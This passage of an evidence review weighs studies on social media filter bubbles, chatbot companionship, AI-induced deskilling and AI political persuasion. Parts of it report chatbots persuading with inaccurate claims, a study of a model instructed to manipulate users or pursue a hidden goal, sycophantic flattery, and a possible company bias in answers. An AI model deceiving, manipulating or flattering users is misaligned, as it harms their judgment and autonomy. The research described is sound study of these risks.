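However, a group's average doesn't show which of its members changed, and inferring individual effects from group trends is a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. Perhaps the few older people on social media became much more polarised while the rest didn't change. The table allows a rough test. If social media users made up a fifth of the oldest group and accounted for its whole rise, they would have moved by about 1.9 points on average (0.38 ÷ 0.2). If they made up four fifths of the youngest group, the figure there would be about 0.06 (0.05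 ÷ 0.8). Social media would have to affect older users some 30 times as much as younger ones, which is hard to believe.

A better reply is that the internet also affects people who are not online. A 78-year-old who has never used Facebook may watch television news that has become angrier to compete with it, vote for a party whose politicians now try to appeal to its users, and argue with a grandson who reads it. Boxell and colleagues accept that such spillovers are possible, but say they would have to be quite large compared with the direct effect for the internet to be the main cause of rising polarization.

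The reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim. Pariser worried about what tailored information does to the person who receives it, and comparing age groups can't test for effects that reach everybody.

### Twelve countries

Comparing whole countries avoids part of this problem, because a country's total includes the spillovers within it. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro combined 149 surveys covering about four decades in twelve wealthy democracies. In the United States, affective polarisation rose from 27.4 points out of 100 in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. The American trend, 5.6 points a decade, was the steepest. Polarisation rose more slowly in five other countries and fell in six, including Germany, where it fell by 3.7 points a decade. Polarisation did not rise faster where internet use grew faster.

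Germans went online too without becoming more polarised, so the internet can't be enough by itself to polarise a country. It could still contribute. Internet use grew in all twelve countries, and an effect common to all of them would hardly show up in the differences between them. With only twelve cases, a moderate relationship would also be easy to miss.

The timing gives the internet theory some support. After 2000, polarisation trended upwards in ten of the twelve countries, and the American trend steepened from 0.28 to 0.93 points a year. But Boxell and colleagues could statistically distinguish only the American rise from no change, partly because most countries had six surveys or fewer in that period.

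Many other things changed after 2000, so confounding is likely. A confounder is a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, or that happens to change along with the cause. Demographic change is one possible confounder. Boxell (2018), in *Demographic Change and Political Polarization in the United States*, estimates that it accounts for 25 to 59 per cent of the rise in American polarisation between 1984 and 2016, assuming each demographic group's tendency to polarise stayed fixed. Anyone who plotted polarisation against internet use would wrongly attribute that share to the internet.

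### Broadband and the price of laying cable

A natural experiment can reduce confounding. Researchers look for something outside people's control, such as a law, that gave some people more access to a technology than others. American states, for example, have differed in how much they let towns charge companies for laying cable under streets and parks. In states that kept these charges low, broadband cost less to build and more companies offered it.

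Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar (2015), in *The Hostile Audience*, linked these rules to surveys of 114,803 Democrats and Republicans from 2004 and 2008. They measured hostility as the difference between people's ratings of the two presidential candidates, on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimate that if every state had adopted the loosest rules, average hostility would have risen from 0.65 to about 0.67, or roughly 0.1 standard deviations.

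The method works only if the rules affected hostility solely through broadband. If conservative states had looser rules and angrier voters, the comparison would be misleading. Lelkes and colleagues found no link between the rules and a state's ideology, income, education or level of polarisation in 2000. They also found a somewhat smaller effect in the same direction when they replaced the rules with hilly terrain, which makes cable expensive for reasons unrelated to politics. These checks make the result fairly credible. It is imprecise, though, because the rules vary only between states, so the study in effect compares 48 states rather than 114,803 people.

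The study also shows how a national trend can mislead. Broadband spread quickly between 2004 and 2008, yet average hostility on this measure fell by about 0.06 after allowing for differences between counties. The candidates and some of the questions also changed between those years. The comparison between states suggests that broadband raised hostility by about 0.02 while other factors lowered it, but a chart of the two national trends would suggest that broadband made people less hostile.

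This is evidence of harm from the internet, but not of a filter bubble. Both surveys came before Google extended personalised search to everyone. Lelkes and colleagues suspect the harm arose simply because people with faster connections read more of everything. Suppose someone reads 20 agreeable articles and 10 opposing ones a month. If broadband doubles both numbers, the surplus of agreeable articles grows from 10 to 20, but a log study that measured only the mix would find no change. In a separate set of browsing records, people with broadband visited partisan sites about twice as much as people with dial-up.

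Other natural experiments show effects in the same direction. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly consistent pattern in which social media or internet access increases polarisation, hate crime and support for populists, and lowers trust. These findings are compatible with the age comparison, because the internet can make people somewhat more hostile without being the main reason that American hostility doubled.

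### AI use and critical thinking

In most surveys about AI, researchers ask people once how much they use AI and how they are doing, then calculate whether the answers are correlated. These surveys have neither comparable data from many earlier years nor a natural experiment to draw on.

In *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Gerlich surveyed 666 people of various ages and education levels and interviewed 50 of them. According to PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025), participants reported how much they used AI tools and how often they handed mental tasks to them (cognitive offloading), and Gerlich measured their critical thinking through both self-ratings and performance. People who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, and cognitive offloading statistically accounted for much of the link. The link was strongest among the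 youngest users, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

The survey can't show that AI use came before weak critical thinking. People who dislike effortful thinking may be quicker to hand it to a chatbot, in which case weak critical thinking would cause AI use. The offloading result doesn't rule out this reverse causation, because those people would also offload more.

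Reverse causation can also make a technology look beneficial. Margondai and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies in which older adults who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Technology may protect the mind, or people whose memory is failing may stop using computers. Anyone who dismisses Gerlich's correlation because of possible reverse causation should be equally careful with this one.

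Age is an obvious confounder in Gerlich's survey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 young people and 20 of 100 older people use AI heavily. Young people average 50 on a test of critical thinking and older people 70, however much they use AI. The heavy users then average 54, because most of them are young, and the light users average 66. AI use appears to lower scores by 12 points although it has no effect. Researchers can remove this problem by comparing people of the same age, but they can't do the same for a trait they didn't measure.

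Self-reports add further errors. People are poor at remembering how long they spend on an app. Random mistakes usually make a real relationship look weaker, but other mistakes can create a false one. A self-critical person may say both that they rely on AI too much and that they don't think hard enough, while a more confident person with the same habits says neither. Performance tests avoid relying on people's own ratings of their thinking, and records of actual use would do the same for their AI use.

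### Does loneliness come before the chatbot?

Researchers can learn more about what came first by surveying the same people repeatedly, a design called a panel. They can also compare each person's answers with that person's earlier ones, so fixed traits such as upbringing can't explain the result. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* used this kind of comparison and found that polarisation was only 0.03 standard deviations higher when people had used Twitter.

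In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times in a year. They tested whether social use of chatbots predicted later loneliness and whether loneliness predicted later use. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people whose social use of chatbots increased tended to become lonelier later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict any significant loss of connection.

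Whether chatbot use predicts loneliness depends on the measure of loneliness. Folk and Dunn suggest there could be a cycle in which lonely people turn to chatbots and then become lonelier. Their broader measure was more stable, which left less change for chatbot use to predict, so the null result is only weak evidence that chatbots do no harm. They call the analysis exploratory and advise caution.

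Even if chatbot use clearly comes before loneliness, another event may have caused both. Losing a job, for example, could lead someone to start talking to a chatbot that week and make them steadily lonelier over the following months.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied heavier users. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI between September 2024 and September 2025, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. Participants reported how intensively they used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and confided in them, and how satisfied, supported and lonely they felt.

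How people used chatbots in the first survey did not directly predict their well-being a year later. Zhang and colleagues did find a small indirect link, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users in the second survey had lower well-being. Through this link, use that was one standard deviation more intense in the first survey predicted well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later.

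The important half of that chain, the link between chatbot use and well-being, comes only from the second survey. It measured both at the same time, so reverse causation is as possible here as in Gerlich's study. A person whose relationship ended in the sixth month might well see fewer people, feel worse and talk more to a chatbot by the twelfth. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for well-being at the start, but that can't account for events between the surveys.

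They also propose that companions displace human contact, because heavier users in the second survey spent less time with other people. But they asked about this only in the second survey, so nobody can tell whether human contact fell. These users may have been seeing few people all along.

Zhang and colleagues also lost 63 per cent of their original participants, mostly because these people had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers used a standard statistical correction, but it can't show what happened to the people who dropped out.

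Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes earlier work from the same laboratory, in which people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. If the companions caused the lower well-being, an average over all users would understate the harm to the loneliest. The link may instead exist because people seek support when they are unhappy.

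### Doctors before and after AI

A colonoscopy study comes closer to measuring a loss of skill, because it used clinical records of doctors' performance instead of their opinions of it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors who had begun using AI to help them find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies these doctors performed without AI before and after its use became routine. Margondai and colleagues report that the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

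In 1,000 colonoscopies, doctors would find adenomas in 224 patients instead of 284, a fall of 6 percentage points, or about 21 per cent. If lost skill explains the fall, the doctors will miss some growths they would once have found.

Lost skill is not the only explanation. The patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument, and doctors who hurry miss more. Only nineteen doctors took part, so a few of them could have had a large influence on the result. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is surprising if the doctors had become less skilled. However, those results may have been too imprecise to reveal a moderate decline. An earlier randomised trial also found that this type of AI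 did not improve detection, so it is less obvious that doctors had come to rely on it.

A comparison group would have helped a great deal. Suppose the detection rate at clinics without AI had fallen from 28 to 25 per cent over the same months, perhaps because of a change in who was referred. Half of the 6-point fall would then probably have nothing to do with AI. If the rate at those clinics had stayed at 28 per cent, deskilling would be a much stronger explanation. The study is a good reason to test doctors' unaided performance regularly, but it doesn't prove that AI reduced it.

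### A survey begun before the technology spread

Boxell and colleagues could compare age groups because the American National Election Studies had asked people how they felt about the parties long before most of them were online. The survey added a question about internet access in 1996, when fewer than 40 per cent of adults under 40 had it. Researchers had much less time to collect comparable data before generative AI became widely used. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, 39.4 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 reported using generative AI, according to a survey that Margondai and colleagues cite.

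A panel that began in 2021 could have asked people every year about their loneliness, time spent with others and news habits, and given them a short reasoning test. It would have recorded how lonely future companion users were before they had a companion. If their loneliness was already rising, researchers could have compared them with people whose loneliness was rising just as fast but who never started using a chatbot. The panel would also have provided the earlier measure of human contact that Zhang and colleagues lack, and kept the wording of its questions the same each year. Zhang and colleagues changed how they asked about companionship between their two surveys, which makes the answers harder to compare.

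Such a panel would have narrowed the argument over whether AI use or people's problems came first, which now takes up much of the discussion of these surveys. It would not have been an experiment, because people would have chosen when to start using AI, and some would have started just as their lives were getting worse. It also would not have isolated effects that reach non-users.

Surveys that asked about loneliness before 2022 can supply part of the missing baseline if they return to the same people and add questions about chatbots. New surveys could also help in places where few people use AI yet. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that fewer than 10 per cent of people use it across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Researchers who begin a survey there now could still record what people were like before most of them used chatbots.

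## Short experiments with random assignment

It is hard to tell from surveys whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. Random assignment removes that doubt. The cheapest randomised experiments take less than an hour. Researchers recruit people online, show them a feed or let them talk to a chatbot, and question them straight afterwards. Experiments of this kind have found little change in political opinions from video recommendations but considerable change from chatbots.

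### A copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked and worked like YouTube, which let them change the recommendations without the company's help. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. The first three went like this:

1. Participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).
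2. About a week later, participants watched an opening video on the same subject. Liberals got a liberal video and conservatives a conservative one, while chance decided for moderates.
3. After each video, participants picked the next from four recommendations, which the researchers drew from YouTube's own. A balanced system offered two videos from each side. A slanted system offered three from the side of the video they had just watched and one from the other. Chance decided who got which system.
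4. After up to five videos, which took 23 minutes on average, participants answered the questions again.

Compared with the balanced system, the slanted system led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often. These differences were clear, though *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* plays down the effect on viewing. That summary comes from CSSLab, a University of Pennsylvania laboratory involved in the work.

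Opinions hardly changed, and almost all the differences between the slanted and balanced groups were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where the slanted system made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole idea. Participants watched a fixed series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The researchers had to construct the increasingly extreme series themselves, because YouTube's real recommendations did not become more extreme from one video to the next. According to CSSLab, it did not make viewers more extreme either.

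These null results rule out large immediate effects. The smallest difference that the first three experiments could reliably detect ranged from 0.02 to 0.04. For conservatives in the gun control experiment, the confidence interval reached 0.04. One step on a five-point question is worth 0.25 on this scale, so a change of 0.04 would result if 16 per cent of people moved one step on every question. That is far from mass radicalisation, but it would be a useful effect for a political campaign to get from 23 minutes of video.

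The difference between the two systems was also mild. Participants made up to four choices, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points is a quarter to half of one video. Starting moderates on a liberal rather than a conservative video was a stronger contrast, and it shifted their opinions by two or three times the smallest effect of ranking that the experiments could reliably detect. The videos could evidently persuade people, but the slanted ranking changed too little of what they watched to affect their opinions much.

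### Why one sitting can't settle years of use

Suppose a slanted feed moves a viewer's opinion by 0.01 in each weekly sitting, too little for these experiments to detect. If none of that change fades, a year of viewing moves the opinion by 0.52, more than half the scale. If half the accumulated change fades between sittings, the total never exceeds 0.02. An experiment that measures opinions once, straight after viewing, can't show which of these is happening.

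Andrew Guess, one of the researchers, makes a similar point in an interview quoted in *YouTube's Algorithm and its Effect on Political Polarization* (Pavlak, 2025). He says the team can rule out modest short-term effects, but that estimating long-term ones may require assumptions about how persuasion fades.

Liu and colleagues defend the length of their sessions by citing a decade of persuasion studies in the journal *PNAS*. The median participant in those studies saw the material for only 101 seconds, yet many of the studies found strong effects. This is good evidence that 23 minutes can be long enough to change a mind, but it doesn't address Pariser's worry about the effects of living with a personalised feed. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed effects on a small, susceptible group.

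### Conversations that change opinions

The chatbot experiments use a much stronger treatment. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with a language model that was trying to persuade them, then rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The experiments covered 19 models, 707 political issues and more than 91,000 of these conversations.

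The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted people's views 11.8 points more than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For an older version of GPT-4o, the difference was 8.6 points. The researchers call these percentage points, but they measure average movement on an agreement scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Many people may have gone from mild to strong agreement, or from strong to mild disagreement.

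Conversation itself made a difference. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 9. The researchers also tested several ways of making models more persuasive:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Generating at least 12 replies and sending the one that a second model predicts will persuade most (freely available models) | 2.3 |
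| Telling the model to give facts and evidence, rather than just to persuade | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the user's views and characteristics | 0.4 |

Tailoring, Pariser's main worry, added the least. The larger gains came from methods that anyone who controls a model can apply to all its users at once.

The UN panel's figures of 51 and 27 per cent also come from these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This may be because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

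Changing voters' minds about candidates is harder than changing their minds about issues, because they have usually heard a lot about the candidates already. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The chatbots persuaded voters mainly with facts and evidence, some of it inaccurate.

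A shift of 3.9 points out of 100 is close to the shift of 0.04 out of 1 that the YouTube experiment on gun control could not rule out. The comparison is rough because the scales measure different things. But "limited effects" of recommendations and "effective persuasion" by chatbots can refer to numbers of about the same size.

### Chatbots against people who persuade for a living

Comparing a chatbot with a control group that hears no argument can show only that the chatbot persuades. Testing the manipulation claim also requires comparing it with the adverts and canvassers that campaigns already use. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video that had worked well in earlier research. In the video, a teacher argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college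 fees that states charge residents. The chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. In a second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than ordinary campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds.

That result has not held for newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven of them in two experiments and found that they were more persuasive than campaign adverts. The models persuaded people much more when arguing for the Democratic position than for the Republican one, so averaging the two would hide a sizeable difference.

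Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against tougher opponents, 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many returned for a second round after coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The table gives the average shift compared with a chat about a non-political subject.

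| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

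Participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up (the correlation was 0.05). People's own sense of being lied to therefore gives them little protection.

The typed format favored the AI, because canvassers normally talk to people in person at their door. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so the human persuaders could not use prepared answers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that people may respond differently to someone they already know. The result is strong evidence about text conversations between strangers, which campaigns do use, but it doesn't show that AI is generally more persuasive than people.

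Most of the effect fades. In *The levers*, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the expert study's researchers questioned their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A lasting shift of 1.9 points from one conversation of about 14 minutes is still surprising, but it is much smaller than the immediate effect that headlines report.

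### From opinions to actions

People often agree with a cause but do nothing about it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to pig welfare. To sign a petition, participants had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it. A conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. A point here is one percent of participants, whereas a point on an agreement scale measures how strongly someone agrees.

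The control group talked with a chatbot about an unrelated subject, such as recycling, then got the same invitation to sign. Some of the effect may come simply from spending several minutes on the cause, which a leaflet or a volunteer might also get people to do. The experiments show that AI can prompt political action, but not that it does so better than older methods.

The donation experiment in the expert study does make that comparison. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

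The strategies that change opinions may not be the ones that get people to act. In the second petition experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, against 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine several techniques. The model increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, but changed opinions mostly among those who didn't. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two effects across the versions they tested, but with only 15 versions in one experiment and 8 in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

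If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, a campaign could use AI to mobilise its own supporters, and an opinion survey would miss most of the effect.

None of this is necessarily manipulation. A chatbot that changes someone's mind with accurate facts does them no wrong. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and tested their company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with questions about public policy, finance and health.

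Participants talked either with a model instructed to use manipulative tactics or with one that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive. A control group read cards that also favoured one side, a more demanding comparison than a neutral chat. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, though results differed between topics and countries. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely it was to succeed. An audit that counts such tactics, like De Freitas's audit of companion apps' goodbyes, is therefore a poor guide to how much the tactics affect users.

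### From the laboratory to the electorate

An experiment of this kind measures what happens to people who take part in a conversation. To estimate the effect on an electorate, one also has to know how many people would have such a conversation and how much of the effect would last:

average shift = shift per person × share of voters reached × share of the effect that lasts.

Suppose that a chatbot moves people by 4 points, reaches 2 per cent of voters, and half of the effect lasts until election day. The average voter then moves by

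4 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.04 points.

The laboratory effect is a hundred times as large as the effect on the electorate. If only 15 per cent of the effect lasts, roughly the share that remained after five to ten months in the expert study, the average shift across the electorate falls to 0.012 points.

Chen and colleagues tried to find out how many people a campaign could reach. They bought adverts from Meta, Facebook's parent company, inviting people to talk with a chatbot about politics, and one version offered a dollar for doing so. Of the 8,253 people who saw that version, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages, or fewer than 1 in 100. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. If 5 per cent of those led to a lasting change of mind, the campaign would gain about 57,000 supporters, or 0.04 per cent of the people who saw the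 advert.

That number could still matter in a close race if the campaign found those votes in the right places, as 537 votes in Florida decided the 2000 presidential election. But Chen and colleagues' "votes" are people who came to support a policy on college fees, and that may not change how they vote.

They also calculated the cost of persuading one person. A conversation cost $3.68 with the unpaid adverts, and 20 conversations produced one lasting change of mind, so the cost was about $74. Other ways of recruiting people brought this down to $48. They estimated that YouTube adverts cost $100 per person persuaded, which makes chatbots look cheaper.

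The comparison depends on assumptions that favour the chatbots. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advert's laboratory effect survives in real life, where people look away or resent the interruption. They used the lowest answer, 1 per cent. The median answer was 14 per cent, which would reduce the cost of the adverts to about $7. They also assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect outside the laboratory, although they noticed that people who came through Meta were less willing to engage than paid participants. By the median estimate, adverts were between seven and ten times cheaper than the chatbots of early 2025. Newer models are more persuasive, but they would have to be many times more so to close that gap.

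Ben Tappin, who worked on several of the persuasion experiments, makes the point more generally in the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. In the invented example, a chatbot twice as persuasive would raise the average shift from 0.04 to 0.08 points, while one that reached 40 per cent of voters would raise it to 0.8. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, also argues that fears about AI persuasion are probably exaggerated. They expect most people to keep consuming little political news whether or not they use AI.

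The best reply is that companies may no longer have to recruit users for their chatbots. Chen and colleagues had to buy adverts because their chatbot was unknown. OpenAI already has more than a billion weekly users, and a company with that many could make its chatbot favour one party and reach them without adverts. In that case the 2 per cent in the example would be much too low.

Still, most people don't use chatbots to discuss elections. If the chatbot reached only the 8 per cent of American adults who use one for election information, the average shift across all adults would be 0.16 points. And someone who asks where to vote gets a short answer rather than fourteen minutes of argument. The effect could grow with repeated conversations or shrink as people get used to them, and single-session experiments can't show which.

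The argument from exposure is therefore persuasive for campaigns and foreign governments, which have to find an audience. It is much less reassuring about chatbot companies, whose products people already consult. They could influence many users slightly, through answers that nobody would recognise as a campaign.

### Flattery after a quarrel

Audits show that chatbots flatter people, but not how the flattery affects them. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University had about 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version that readily took the user's side or one that was less affirming. People who talked with the flattering version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing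 to use it again.

This is direct evidence for part of the dependence claim, since people preferred the chatbot that made them less inclined to make peace.

The experiment measured what people intended to do, not whether anyone apologised. It also can't show which group judged the quarrel better. Some participants were presumably in the right, and a sceptical chatbot may have persuaded them to make an apology they didn't owe. A friend who hears only one side of a quarrel often takes that side too, so it would be useful to know whether the flattering chatbot was any worse.

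### Working without the AI

Gerlich's survey could not show whether using AI weakens people's thinking or weaker thinkers use more AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by assigning AI help at random. The researchers gave 354 Americans 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get the solution by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. People who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

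Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers excluded people. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, but people with the AI could pass this check by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group lost more of its weakest members before the comparison began.

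The researchers noticed the problem and ran a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone took a short test before anyone had access to the AI, and the researchers used that test to decide whom to exclude. The AI group solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the control group 77 per cent, so the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, or 0.20 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36). The AI group skipped 10 per cent of the problems and the control group 7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

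The second experiment therefore supports the claim about performance better than the claim about persistence. Grace Liu and colleagues found that people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers skipped 13 per cent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5 per cent and solved about as many as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison was not randomized. The groups' similar scores on the first test make it more credible, but people who asked for answers may also have cared less about a task that didn't reward correct answers.

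Lack of practice may explain the lower scores. The control group had just worked through 11 problems by themselves, while many people in the AI group had worked through few or none. If that is the reason, the AI took away a chance to improve an ability rather than damaging it. The result may be much the same for a student, but it may matter little to someone who will always have the tool.

Annoyance at losing the AI could also have affected the results. The researchers tried to account for this by giving the control group a sidebar and then removing it. But that sidebar contained only solutions people had already seen, so losing it was hardly comparable to losing an AI that answered everything. A test the next day would help distinguish temporary irritation from a lasting decline, and classroom trials have followed students for longer.

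### The brain study that became a headline

The most famous experiment on this question is far smaller. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, released in June 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had 54 people write essays while wearing EEG caps, which record the brain's electrical activity. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used neither. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked, and most of them struggled to quote from the essays they had just written.

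News outlets and social media users soon turned this into a story about ChatGPT rotting people's brains. The researchers had not claimed this, and they asked journalists to avoid terms such as "brain rot" and "damage". A picture of a brain made the story more appealing than one about a test on fractions.

With 18 people in each group, a simple comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 0.95 standard deviations or more. A difference has to reach roughly 0.7 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2, as in the second fractions experiment, any significant result would exaggerate it more than threefold. Liu and colleagues cite the essay study as an example of evidence from a small sample.

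Lower brain activity while people write with ChatGPT also doesn't show that they have become worse at writing without it. To test for a lasting effect, the researchers needed to observe ChatGPT users writing unaided. They did this in a fourth session, in which people switched between using ChatGPT and writing unaided, but only 18 of the 54 participants took part.

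## Field experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

Researchers in the fractions and essay experiments gave people a task and watched them do it. In a field experiment, researchers change something people already use and follow them in ordinary life, often for weeks. This design suits the filter bubble claim because researchers can change the feeds of randomly chosen users and later ask them about politics.

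Academics and researchers at Meta ran the largest such experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the American election of November 2020. Meta could not block publication, the academics took no payment, and the team registered its analysis plans before the data were available. Participants accepted an invitation at the top of their feeds and answered surveys before and after the election.

### Three changes to the feed

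In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed, while a control group kept the ranked one. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December and had more than 20,000 participants on each platform. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The researchers detected no change in polarisation or other political attitudes.

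The null result is hard to interpret because the switch changed several things at once. Seeing fewer insults might make people less hostile, but seeing more falsehoods might make them more hostile, and the two effects could cancel out.

In a companion experiment of similar size and length, the same team removed posts that other users had reshared on Facebook. This reduced political knowledge but not polarisation, according to Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023). Reshared posts contain a lot of political news, so a change that might slow rumours also deprived people of some information.

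The third experiment came closest to testing Pariser's fear. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured what the 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month saw. Software estimated the politics of each user and of their friends, pages and groups. The median user got 50.4 per cent of their posts from like-minded sources and 14.7 per cent from the opposing side. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Most of these posts were not about politics, which made up about 7 per cent of what the median user saw.

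The researchers then pushed like-minded sources down the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers for the same three months.

| Source of posts | Ordinary feed | Feed with like-minded sources pushed down |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The experiment did not detectably change any of eight political attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations (SD) of zero. The eighth was 0.056 SD, towards judging candidates more along party lines. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight. They also ran 272 tests on subgroups, such as people with extreme views or little political knowledge, and none showed a clear effect.

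The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues is strong evidence that a more mixed feed does not quickly make people more moderate, but the change in political material was small. The average person in the control group saw 143 like-minded posts a day, compared with 92 in the treated group. If about 7 per cent of those were political, the treatment removed three or four like-minded political posts a day. Nyhan and colleagues reply that a nonpolitical post can still signal which side its author is on, which is why they pushed down everything from like-minded sources.

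The researchers reduced like-minded posts but, for ethical reasons, did not test an increase, which might harden opinions even if a reduction doesn't soften them.

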